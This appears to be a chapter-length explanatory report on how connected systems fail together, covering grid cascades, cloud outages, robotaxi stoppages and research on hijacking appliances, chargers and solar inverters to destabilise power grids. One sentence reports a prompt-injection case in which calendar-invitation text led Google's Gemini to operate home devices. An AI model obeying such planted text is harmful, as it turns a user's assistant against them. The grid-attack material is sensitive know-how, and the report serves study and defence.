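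ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission system operators, published the final report in March 2026, written by a panel of 49 experts from grid operators, regional coordination centres and regulators. The panel found many interacting factors behind the blackout, including oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, differing approaches to voltage regulation, rapid drops in output and generator disconnections. According to ENTSO-E's investigation page, *28 April 2025 Blackout*, this was the first blackout in the continental European grid to involve cascading generator disconnections together with rising voltage.

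The blackout raised doubts about Spain's dependence on renewable energy. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026) reports that ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, said the problem was voltage control, not renewables. ENTSO-E represents grid operators, so it has an interest in the answer, but experts from two unaffected operators chaired the panel, and regulators took part.

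The main mechanism was a cascade, in which each disconnection helped create the conditions for the next. The plants did not need to exchange messages, because voltage physically linked them. Balkan Green Energy News' *ENTSO-E publishes final report on 2025 Spain, Portugal blackout* notes that the voltage surge developed so quickly that operators had little time to intervene. The cascade did not require AI, since a relay with a fixed voltage limit can make the decision to disconnect.

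### Data centres that disconnected together

At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, a device that protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230 kV transmission line in Virginia. The grid then lost about 1,500 MW of demand, all of it from data centres. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, reconstructed the event in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

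Many faults on power lines are temporary, so automatic equipment disconnects a line and then tries to reconnect it. This line had such equipment at both ends, and each end was set to try three times. Because the fault was permanent, the attempts caused further short circuits, and the area had six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Each dip lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds, and voltage in the area where the data centres disconnected fell to between 25% and 40% of normal. The grid's protection cleared every fault correctly.

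Data centres have batteries or flywheels to keep their computers running through such dips. Many battery systems return the data centre to grid power within milliseconds. But many sites also counted the dips, and typically three within a minute would move the site to backup power until somebody reconnected it by hand. The third dip came about 16 seconds after the first, and at that moment about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid and stayed off for hours.

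This was mainly a common-cause event. The sites received the same disturbance and many followed the same kind of rule, so they disconnected together without one causing another to do so. Two sensible rules also conflicted, because the line's equipment kept trying to restore service and the data centres counted the dip from each attempt towards disconnecting. Simple counters and timers were enough to produce both problems. If the attempts had been spaced to cause no more than two dips in any minute, a rule that required three would not have triggered. NERC therefore recommends that grid companies consider the possible loss of demand when they set the timing of these attempts.

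The consequences in 2024 were mild. With less demand, the grid's frequency rose from 60 Hz to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7% above its nominal level, and operators disconnected equipment that was supporting the voltage. NERC was concerned about how much demand was lost, because planners had prepared for large power plants to disconnect suddenly but not for customers to do so. NERC (2026) has since published a similar review of cryptocurrency mines that reduce their demand during routine faults.

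A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, the regional grid operator, a mechanical failure put another 230 kV line in Northern Virginia out of service at 7.56 am, and data centres using 2,970 MW disconnected. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused a second group, using 1,099 MW, to disconnect. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of the two figures, and calls the event the largest of its kind in PJM's history.

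A shared disturbance caused the first group to leave, and its departure caused the second to leave, so a common-cause event started a cascade. In megawatts, the second wave was 0.37 times the size of the first. If *R* had stayed at 0.37, a third wave of about 400 MW would have followed, but PJM describes only two waves. Operators reduced generation and lowered the voltage, and PJM brought the imbalance between supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes.

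Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the data centres were too sensitive and disconnected too early. PJM had also seen wind and solar plants disconnect during minor disturbances, and it adopted voluntary guidelines for them in 2019. Six days before the July event, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit enforceable standards for data centres and similar customers by the end of 2026. The first set will not specify which dips in voltage or frequency these sites must withstand without disconnecting. PJM expects those requirements in 2027.

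## Devices that depend on a cloud service

The data centres in Virginia left the grid, but backup power kept their computers running. When the software inside a data centre fails, the failure affects devices elsewhere that depend on its instructions. A heater in the office building, for example, still has electricity and a working relay but no longer receives commands. What the heater does then depends on which jobs the supplier moved to the cloud and how the designer made it behave when the service is unavailable.

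### What a supplier can put in the cloud

A cloud service can make a device's decisions, such as when to heat a room. It can also carry the user's commands. A phone app may send "19 °C" to a server in another country, which forwards it to a heater two metres from the phone. The service can deliver software updates and check identities before a lock opens. Some services connect the device to a person who answers queries from it.

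The effect of losing a cloud service depends on what the service did. A heater whose set point is decided remotely gets no new one. If the service carried the user's commands, the heater may run exactly as planned, but the person in the room cannot turn it down. A lock that relies on the service to check identity cannot distinguish an employee from a stranger. A missed update usually makes no difference that day, but a known fault stays unrepaired.

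### What a device does when contact ends

A device first has to detect that it has lost contact. Typically the server sends a regular signal, and the device treats the connection as lost if no signal arrives within a time limit. It cannot distinguish a crashed server from a slow one, so a short limit causes false alarms, while a long one leaves the device acting on an old command. If a heater warms a room by 3 °C an hour, a ten-minute limit allows at most half a degree of unwanted heating, but for a moving car even two seconds can be too long.

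The device can then hold its last command, stop, return to a default, or decide locally. None of these responses is safe for every device, as four examples show. The ventilator in these examples is the hospital machine that breathes for a patient.

| Device | Hold the last command | Stop | Return to a default | Decide locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heater | Overheats the room if the command was "on" | Pipes may freeze in winter | 15 °C protects the pipes but may be too cold for a frail resident | Works as long as the heater's own sensor does |
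| Door lock | May stay open to burglars or shut to residents | Releases or stays shut, depending on the design | Unlocked suits a fire, locked suits a burglary | A stored list of badges works, but still admits somebody dismissed an hour ago |
| Ventilator | Keeps the patient breathing until their needs change | Can kill within minutes | Settings for an adult may injure a child | Adapts to the patient, but a faulty sensor can mislead it |
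| Moving car | Leaves the road at the next bend | May block traffic or an ambulance | Pulling over requires a free space and working sensors | Keeps driving, but may meet a situation it cannot handle |

Even a simple default often requires some local control. A heater, for example, needs a thermometer to hold 15 °C. Mechanical design can sometimes remove the dilemma. A door handle that always works from the inside lets people escape a fire while the door stays locked from the outside.

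### Old commands, repeated commands and the rush to reconnect

Reconnecting causes problems too. Suppose a resident taps "heater on" at 6 pm while the heater is offline, gives up, and leaves for the weekend. If the server stores the command and delivers it at 9 pm, the heater warms an empty flat. An expiry time on the command would prevent this, provided the heater's clock is right.

Commands can also arrive twice. If the heater carries out a command but its confirmation gets lost, the server cannot detect whether the command or the confirmation went missing, so it sends the command again. Repeating "set to 21 °C" does no harm, but repeating "raise by 2 °C" warms the room by 4 °C. Designers can avoid this by using commands that specify the final state, or by numbering commands so that the device ignores repeats.

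The largest problem comes when many devices reconnect at once. Suppose 100,000 thermostats contact a server that can admit 500 a second, and each sends a new request if it gets no answer within 30 seconds. The server admits 15,000 in that time. The other 85,000 send new requests, which queue behind their old ones. The server then spends 170 seconds processing the expired requests, and by the time it reaches the new ones, those have expired too. It runs at full speed without admitting any more thermostats, which engineers call congestive collapse. If each thermostat had first waited a random time of up to five minutes, about 333 requests a second would have arrived, and the server could have handled them all.

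### The Amazon outage of 19–20 October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. From 11.48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025, software in its Northern Virginia region could not make new connections to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the failure to the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that translates names into the network addresses of machines.

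A service like DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, and AWS uses software to keep them current. A program called the Planner monitors the load balancers (machines that distribute requests among servers) and periodically writes a new plan for which ones to use. Three programs called Enactors then apply the plan. They work independently in separate locations, so updates continue if one fails. Before applying a plan, each Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the one already in force.

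On the night of the outage, the following happened:

1. One Enactor began to apply a plan but met unusual delays and had to keep retrying.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans.
3. A second Enactor quickly applied one of these newer plans to every address, then started a clean-up that deletes much older plans.
4. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check at the start no longer meant anything.
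5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the live one, and the main address had no machines behind it.

The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that stopped every Enactor from making further updates, so people had to repair it by hand. In effect, the first Enactor had carried out a stale command. Checking at the moment of each change, instead of only at the start, would have blocked it.

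Engineers identified the DNS problem at 12.38 am and restored all the records by 2.25 am. The outage lasted until 2.20 pm, almost 12 hours after they had fixed the original fault.

Much of the delay came from EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. Virtual servers that were already running kept working. But a management program has to renew a "lease" on each physical machine every few minutes, and it needs DynamoDB to do so. While DynamoDB was down, leases expired, and the machines affected could not host new virtual servers. When DynamoDB recovered, the program tried to restore leases across the whole fleet. There were so many that attempts timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue.

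This was congestive collapse, as with the thermostats, and AWS had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4.14 am engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting the computers that ran the program, which emptied their queues. All the leases were back by 5.28 am.

New virtual servers could now start, but a backlog delayed their network settings. AWS's load balancers use health checks to remove machines that do not respond properly. Some checks failed only because the settings had not arrived, then passed on the next attempt, so the load balancers kept removing and restoring working machines. This slowed the checking system, and the slow checks triggered an automatic failover that removed still more capacity. At 9.36 am engineers switched off the failover, and the healthy machines returned to service.

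Automated repair was therefore part of the failure at several stages. The original fault depended on redundancy, because it required one Enactor to overtake another. AWS disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix them, and said it would limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove during a failover. It still calls such automation crucial, and updating that many records by hand is hardly realistic. The account comes from the company responsible, but it is detailed and admits several design errors.

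In one smaller failure, AWS's support website moved to another region as designed but then blocked legitimate customers. AWS had designed the website to bypass an account-checking system if that system stopped responding properly, but the system returned invalid answers and the bypass did not prevent the blocking. A door lock with a stored list of badges could fail in the same way. If it used the list only when the server did not respond, it would stay shut when the server wrongly returned "unknown" for every badge.

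The outage also affected users outside Virginia. Some users of Redshift, an AWS data-analysis service, could not run queries in any region because the software relied on the Northern Virginia region to check their credentials. The messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025), which describes the fault as a single point of failure. InfoQ (2025) reports that the outage prompted debate about redundancy, spreading systems across regions and leaving the public cloud. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables elsewhere could still use them, although updates to and from Virginia lagged. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes an earlier failure of the same database that also affected other services in the region.

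### The beds that would not adjust

Eight Sleep makes the Pod, a mattress cover that heats or cools the sleeper, and some of its beds can also raise the sleeper's upper body. According to The Verge, the Pod starts at $2,000, plus at least $17 a month for automatic features. Owners needed an internet connection to change the temperature or position through the company's app, and Eight Sleep offered no offline controls for either.

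Matteo Franceschetti, the chief executive, confirmed that the AWS outage had disrupted some users' sleep, and apologised. Victoria Song, a reviewer at The Verge, woke up with her Pod stuck upright. The details of the overheating come from users' reports. One Reddit user claimed that a bed had set itself to 110 °F (43 °C), the top of its range, and would not turn down, according to Newser's *AWS Outage Made Smart Bed Owners Sweat*. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, reproduces an article in which another user complained of sweating at a setting of +5 that he couldn't lower. Neither complaint is backed by an independent temperature measurement, and they do not show how many beds overheated.

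The two complaints may also describe different faults. A bed that stays warm because its owner cannot reach the controls is keeping its last setting, while one that heats up to its maximum has changed its setting, perhaps because of a stored schedule or a separate bug. The Express Tribune's *AWS outage leaves Eight Sleep smart beds stuck and overheating* (2025) reports that many users could not adjust or disable automated features through the app, which would fit a schedule that kept running because its owner could not stop it.

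Some users still had trouble after AWS announced its recovery, according to The Daily Beast. Facilities Dive points out that the outage also affected people who had not chosen a cloud-controlled product themselves but were in hotels that provide these beds.

Eight Sleep began to release an "outage mode" on Tuesday 21 October, the day after the outage, co-founder Alexandra Zatarain told The Verge (BNN Bloomberg, 2025). It lets the app communicate with the Pod when the cloud is unavailable. The quick release suggests that the beds already had the necessary hardware and lacked only the software. The software may have been missing for commercial reasons. Briefly's *Smart beds leave sleepers hot and bothered during AWS outage* repeats the argument that compulsory connection makes it easier to sell subscriptions, which is plausible but doesn't prove the company's motive.

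The safe state for a bed is not entirely obvious either. Turning off the heat after an hour without contact with the cloud service would protect most sleepers, but lowering the bed automatically might not be safe, because some people sleep propped up for medical reasons.

### Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Driverless taxis from Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes across the city.

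The cars drive with their own software, which treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks a remote employee to confirm its choice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge of confirmation requests created a backlog and delayed the answers. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

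A moderate surge in requests could have caused the backlog. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had about 70 remote operators for some 3,000 cars, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). As a hypothetical example, if each car normally makes one request an hour and each request takes a minute, the operators receive 3,000 requests an hour and can answer 4,200. If about 830 cars in a blackout make four requests an hour instead of one, the total rises to about 5,500. After an hour, 1,300 requests are waiting, and a new one takes almost 19 minutes to reach an operator. Operators who can keep up when cars need help independently can therefore fall behind when one event affects hundreds of cars at once.

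The city's account is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed with the state regulator with the help of the police, fire and emergency departments. It cites Waymo's own figures of 829 cars in the affected area and 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes. In 96% of these, the car eventually continued without manual retrieval. (KQED and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, both refer to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is evidently the number of stoppages.)

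According to the city's records, one stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, another blocked firefighters arriving at the burning substation, and a third obstructed a fire crew in Chinatown. A public transport vehicle waited 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. Both the cars and the people trying to clear them away therefore had difficulty reaching the remote staff.

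SFMTA found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes many more went unrecorded because staff were busy, but concedes that the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the power cut. The city also had reason to stress the disruption, because it was arguing for stricter planning rules and access to Waymo's data. Still, the call records and the blocked ambulance are specific evidence that Waymo's short account leaves out.

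Accounts of the cause differ. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* says that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with their base, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) also reports that the power cut disabled cellular networks. Waymo mentions only the backlog. Both explanations could be true on different streets. Most cars moved off without retrieval, so they were not permanently stranded, but a bystander could not have told whether a car had received a late answer or regained its signal.

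Bryant Walker Smith wrote *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society shortly after the event. He speculated that the cars might have rejected their operators' suggestions, or that a poor system for sorting requests had made the delays escalate. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. An operator who answers requests one by one may tell a car to proceed when it has no room to move, so somebody has to work out which car must go first.

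Smith's larger complaint is about the safe state, which the car industry calls a "minimal risk condition". He has argued for years that the standard needs a minimum requirement for what counts as one. In his view, a car arguably should not be classified as fully self-driving within its service area if it pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for help when a human driver would not.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. Firefighters were called to the substation at 2.18 pm, and Waymo suspended service at 5.55 pm. By then it was too late for a simple recall, and most of the reports to the city came between 6 pm and 8 pm. The mayor was still texting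 Waymo's chief executive about stationary cars that evening, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

### Other fleet stoppages in 2026

The closest parallel came on 31 March 2026 in Wuhan, China, when more than 100 of the internet company Baidu's robotaxis stopped. Some halted in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). One passenger said a message on a screen stated that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. The door opened, so the passenger got out alone. Others were afraid to leave their cars.

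Police reported no injuries, but Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026) mentions online videos of other vehicles rear-ending stationary robotaxis. China then suspended new licences for cars of this type, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026).

The police gave the cause only as a "system malfunction". So many cars stopping on one evening suggests a shared cause, which could have been a cloud service, a faulty update or something else. The Wuhan incident is therefore good evidence that a whole fleet can stop in dangerous places, but weak evidence about cloud control.

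Several Waymo incidents looked similar but had other causes. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that idling cars ran out of battery in holiday gridlock in July. In November, cars stalled on the city's flooded streets. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three Waymos also drove into the same construction zone on 5 November. Cars with the same software may well repeat the same mistake, but Kelety does not give the cause, and human drivers also follow one another into the wrong lane.

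### Cloud control or local control

Central control lets a company repair thousands of machines remotely. After the power cut, Waymo sent its fleet an update with more information about outages so that the cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, by Hogan, reports that the company could again use a software update when it recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 over closed freeway lanes and junctions where police direct traffic. A problem that one car encounters can lead to an improvement in all of them. Engineers can also monitor the fleet and spot a pattern that the owner of a single car would mistake for bad luck.

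A cloud connection can deliver a repair to every car quickly, but the repair may not work, and the same connection can also deliver a new fault. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in May 2026 and issued an update after a robotaxi drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. Another Waymo later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco* (2026), and the San Francisco stoppages followed in November.

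Central control works best when there is warning. *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Waymo withdrew its San Francisco cars at 4 am on 23 November 2026, before the next storms arrived. Hundreds of independent drivers would each have had to make that decision. But an operator can do this only while the cars can still receive its commands and have somewhere to go.

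The case for local control is that it works during an outage. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the Waymos could have pulled over without a mobile signal, and blamed regulators for requiring a connection. By contrast, Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher who formerly advised the US road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Extra remote staff would shorten a queue for help but could not help a car without a signal. Letting cars pull over by themselves would address both problems, provided they can find a safe place to stop, which is hardest in the kind of gridlock that the power cut caused.

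Waymo's cars did nearly all their driving locally, but they still stopped while waiting for a confirmation that they needed only occasionally. A device needs to stay safe without its remote part for as long as an outage may last. The AWS outage lasted more than 14 hours. A software update or a cheaper heating schedule can usually wait that long, but a sleeper who is too hot needs the controls within minutes, and a car in a traffic lane needs a decision within seconds. In these urgent cases, the device should be able to act alone, and the cloud should provide only improvements that can arrive late.

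Local control needs more capable hardware in every device, and a stored list of badges or road closures goes out of date. The fallback also runs so rarely that faults in it can stay hidden for years. AWS had tested its server-launch system at large scale, but after the outage it decided to build additional tests for the recovery process that had collapsed. The owner of the office building could run a simpler test by disconnecting the internet line on a winter evening, with a caretaker on each floor, and checking which heaters still respond and which doors still open.

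## Attacks that reach many connected devices

If a cloud service can turn down 100,000 thermostats before a price peak, an attacker who steals the supplier's login can use it to turn them up. The attack requires no malfunction, because the service delivers the attacker's commands the same way it delivers legitimate ones.

### What a connection offers an attacker

A burglar who picks the lock of the office building gets into one building, but someone who takes over an administrator's account at the lock's supplier may be able to open doors wherever that supplier has customers. An attacker may not need the supplier, because thousands of devices can share one weakness. Mirai, a network of hijacked devices, grew to about 600,000 cameras, routers and video recorders within a few months, largely because their default passwords were easy to guess. Its operators used the devices to flood websites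 with traffic.

An attacker can also falsify a controller's inputs without compromising the controller itself. A thermostat that receives a false reading of 10 °C follows its rule and turns on the heating, much as MCAS followed its rule when a sensor was wrong. Ordinary text can mislead a language model in a similar way. In 2025, Ben Nassi and colleagues showed that text in a calendar invitation could lead Google's Gemini assistant to operate devices in a home. Google added defences against such attacks in response.

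Actions that are harmless on one device can also be harmful when many devices take them at once. Suppose 100,000 homes each have a 1.5 kW heater that is on half the time, independently of the others. Together they draw 75 MW on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.24 MW, because the differences between homes mostly cancel out. An attacker who turns on every heater at once adds another 75 MW, more than 300 times the standard deviation. Each heater normally turns on many times a day, so the households may notice nothing.

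### Hijacked appliances on a simulated grid

In *BlackIoT*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) simulated what such an attack could do to a power grid. They assumed that the attacker already controlled many high-wattage appliances, such as air conditioners and water heaters, and switched them all at the same time.

Their first model was a standard teaching example with nine buses (the junctions where lines, generators and customers meet) and 315 MW of demand. When demand suddenly exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls. Generators disconnect themselves if it falls too far, because low frequency damages them. In the simulation, a 30% jump in demand disconnected every generator in less than 10 seconds. Causing that jump on this very small grid took about 90,000 air conditioners of 1 kW each. On a national grid with 40 GW of demand, a 30% jump would take 12 million.

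The second model used data from the Polish grid. Soltan and colleagues raised demand by only 1%, which was too little to disrupt the grid's frequency but enough to overload some lines. With data from summer 2008, the overloads started a cascade that disconnected 263 lines and cut off 86% of demand. The same increase on the 2004 grid disconnected one line and caused no outage, probably in part because its lines had more spare capacity.

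Soltan and colleagues acknowledged that they had not fully modelled the grid's existing protections, so their cascades might show only the worst case. Mirai's devices could be anywhere in the world, but the researchers noted that the devices hijacked for this attack all have to be on the same grid. They also noted that air conditioners take 10 to 15 seconds to reach full power, which makes a sudden jump in demand harder to produce.

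### The rebuttal

Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, added the missing protections and simulated a real North American regional grid with more than 5,000 buses, which they had agreed not to name. Their results were much less severe:

| Study and grid model | Sudden rise in demand | Air conditioners needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soltan and colleagues, 9 buses | 30% | About 90,000 | All generators disconnect |
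| Soltan and colleagues, Poland 2004 | 1% | About 180,000 | One line fails, no outage |
| Soltan and colleagues, Poland 2008 | 1% | About 210,000 | 263 lines fail, 86% of demand loses power |
| Huang and colleagues, over 5,000 buses | 1% | About 822,000 | No protection has to act |
| Huang and colleagues, over 5,000 buses | 10% | Over 8 million | The grid disconnects 5% of demand and stabilises |
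| Huang and colleagues, over 5,000 buses | 30% | About 24 million | The grid disconnects up to 25% of demand and splits into regions, but no blackout |

The most important addition was automatic load shedding, which disconnects some customers, though not critical ones such as hospitals, when the grid's frequency falls. The modeled grid normally ran at 60 Hz. It disconnected 5% of demand at 59.3 Hz, raising the total to 15% at 58.9 Hz and 25% at 58.3 Hz. Generators could tolerate 58.4 Hz for 30 seconds, so there was usually time to shed load before they disconnected.

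Huang and colleagues also tested this on the nine-bus model. When they left out load shedding, a 15% rise in demand disconnected all the generators. When they included it, the grid disconnected 15% of demand, and every generator and line stayed in service. Since the grid and the attack were the same in both runs, this is strong evidence that load shedding explains the disagreement about frequency. The attack still causes harm with load shedding, because some customers lose power.

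Load shedding cannot explain the Polish result, because a 1% rise barely changes the frequency. The studies differ there on how quickly an overloaded line disconnects. Soltan and colleagues removed a line as soon as it exceeded its rated capacity. Huang and colleagues used a timer that runs faster as the overload grows. With the settings they list, a line with limit *L* that carries a current *I* disconnects after

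*T* = 0.05 × 0.14 / ((*I*/2*L*)^0.02 − 1) seconds

The line disconnects in about 0.9 seconds at three times its limit and in 3.7 seconds at 2.2 times. The timer never disconnects it at or below twice the limit. Soltan and colleagues' assumption is therefore very strict. This one is lenient, because a real line at one and a half times its limit heats up and sags, and may eventually touch a tree.

Huang and colleagues also doubted that the Polish model represented a properly run grid. The N-1 criterion requires operators to keep the grid working after the loss of any single component. To meet it, Texas keeps at least 2,700 MW in reserve, while 1% of its peak demand is about 700 MW. A grid that collapses after a 1% rise in demand probably does not meet the criterion. Soltan and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument, pointing out that losing a power station and adding demand everywhere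 send power along different lines, so a grid that can survive one may not survive the other. Huang and colleagues accepted that the flows would differ but thought a 1% rise was unlikely to overload a line badly enough to matter. They did not rerun the Polish simulation, so the 86% figure is doubtful but not disproved.

In one test, their own grid came close to losing generators. The attacker first raised demand, waited for load shedding, and then cut demand by up to twice as much. The frequency rose to about 61.7 Hz, just under the 61.8 Hz at which generators disconnect immediately. Generators also disconnect after 30 seconds above 61.6 Hz, so the frequency would have had to fall back to that level in that time to keep them connected.

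In *MaDIoT 2.0* (2022), Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah re-examined the conclusion Cardenas had reached in 2019. They argue that existing protections may not be enough against an attacker who knows more about the grid and its current state. In the main 2019 simulations, the attacker spread the extra demand evenly across the grid.

### Car chargers and solar inverters

Electric-car chargers suit this kind of attack better than air conditioners because they draw more power and many are already online. In *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids*, Maksud and Lakshminarayana (2025) looked for the smallest sudden rise in demand that would trigger load shedding in Great Britain, using a 36-zone model from the national grid operator with about 40 GW of demand.

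The threshold was 1,027 MW, or about 2.6% of the 40 GW demand. If each home charger draws 7 kW, that is about 147,000 chargers, all with a car plugged in and ready to charge. With 500 MW of fast-responding batteries, the threshold rose to 1,541 MW. In both cases the frequency settled after the grid disconnected 5% of demand, or about 2 GW. Without the batteries, the attack would therefore cut off roughly twice as much demand as it added, but the simulated grid would not collapse.

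These results fit the 2019 study better than *BlackIoT*, although the British model reached load shedding after a fairly small change. Heavy spinning generators provide inertia, which resists changes in frequency. The model assumes that inertia is constant, but Britain's is falling as renewable power replaces those generators, so the real threshold may be lower at some hours.

The frequency took 28 seconds to reach the load-shedding threshold when Maksud and Lakshminarayana added the 1,541 MW all at once, and 85 seconds when they added it in three steps over five seconds. Even small delays in the devices' responses could therefore give operators more time.

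Lines can overload even when the grid's frequency is protected. *Defending the power grid by segmenting the EV charging cyber infrastructure* (2026) points out that hijacked chargers could still overload lines and transformers in a country whose reserves exceed all the demand the attacker controls. The disputed Polish simulation involved the same mechanism, which depends more on where the chargers are than on their total power.

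Hacking solar inverters gives an attacker much more control over grid voltage than switching heaters on and off. An inverter converts a panel's direct current into alternating current for the grid, and it can also supply or absorb reactive power, which affects voltage. Hui (2025), in *Destabilizing Power Grid and Energy Market by Cyberattacks on Smart Inverters*, found that an attack on Australia's inverters would have a significant effect only with careful planning, but that a fairly low share of the country's distributed solar panels would be enough.

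Most of these studies assume that the attacker already controls enough devices. For *Grid Trouble in Paradise*, Raymaker, Asiamah and colleagues (2026) instead searched internet scans for solar equipment that outsiders could reach. They found 66,379 inverters, monitors and similar systems in more than 150 countries. At least 11,826 appeared to run software with known weaknesses, although the researchers inferred this from version numbers and did not try to break in. About 64% of the systems they had found in an earlier scan were still reachable four months later.

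They then manually examined the exposed equipment on the Hawaiian island of Oahu and identified 41.1 MW of solar capacity that an attacker might be able to control. That is less than 4% of the 1,100 MW peak demand in their 37-bus model of the island. For each bus and line, they calculated the inverter settings that would do the most damage. Voltage should stay within 10% of its normal value, but at 18 buses the worst case was more than 20% below it. Six of the 89 lines could exceed their limits, by up to 12%.

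These are upper bounds. Raymaker and colleagues solved a separate problem for each bus, and the settings that are worst for one bus may not be worst for another, so their results do not show that a single attack would push all 18 voltages that low together. They also assume that the attacker controls every exposed inverter at once. But the study is based on real equipment that people had left exposed to attackers, rather than on hypothetical millions of appliances.

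### The attack on Polish wind and solar farms

On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, attackers damaged control equipment at 30 or more wind and solar farms in Poland. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, describes the attack in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*. The attackers got in through remote-access equipment that accepted a password without a second check, and many of the devices behind it still had their factory passwords. The team could not establish how the attackers first gained access, but operators commonly reuse passwords across sites, so one stolen password may have given access to several farms.

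The damage cut communication between the farms and the companies that run the local grids. Those companies could no longer control the farms remotely, but the turbines and panels kept producing electricity, and the attack did not cause a blackout. Loss of remote control is still dangerous, because an operator may need to reduce a farm's output quickly when a line is overloaded or the grid has too much power. According to CERT Polska, the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation as well, but losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. Raymaker and colleagues cite an estimate that a broader attack could have removed more than 1 GW of generation.

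Huang and colleagues recount that in Ukraine in December 2015, attackers used the control systems of three electricity companies to disconnect substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. The result was very different in Poland, where the attackers mostly destroyed the remote controls instead of using them.

The attackers in Poland also tried to erase data at a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers, but security software blocked them. In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* revealed that the attackers had also stopped a steam turbine and the water treatment system at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. The staff restarted both quickly, and customers kept their heat and electricity.

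The attackers had reached this plant through a wind farm. Both sites used a grid company's private mobile data network, and a configuration error let any device on that network contact any other. The two sites didn't need to communicate, so an engineer who listed only the intended connections would have missed the route. The investigators found that other Polish organisations commonly had the same configuration.

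The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska blamed the attack on a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed it with moderate confidence to a different group.

### How far attacks resemble accidents

An attack and an accident can look the same to control room operators. Both can spread through links that nobody knew about, and a falling frequency triggers load shedding whatever the cause. Accidents can also be as large as the attacks in these simulations. In July 2026, data centres disconnected from the Virginia grid without any attacker, removing about 3,800 MW of demand. That change was far larger than the one that triggers load shedding in the British model, although the one in the model is an increase in demand.

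Attacks and accidental failures have different probabilities, however. A one-in-a-million chance that the server room's three cut-outs fail together no longer applies if an attacker can switch off all three. An attacker can also choose when to act. If a grid is fragile for nine hours a year, a random fault has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening during those hours, but an attacker who can recognise them only has to wait. Soltan and colleagues warn that the live data grid operators publish on demand and generation could help attackers do this. Their two Polish simulations show how much timing can matter, since the same 1% rise caused no outage in one and cut off most of the country in the other.

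An attack poses more risk than a random fault, but less than it would if every attacker were all-knowing. Real attackers cannot always find the worst moment or combination. At the smaller Polish heating plant, the attackers spent about a week exploring the network but still failed to connect to some of the motor controllers, probably because their reconnaissance was incomplete. Soltan and colleagues suggest that an attacker could try repeatedly. But Huang and colleagues observe that each round of load shedding also disconnects some of the hijacked appliances, and that an attacker would need at least five rounds to use up the 25% of demand available for shedding.

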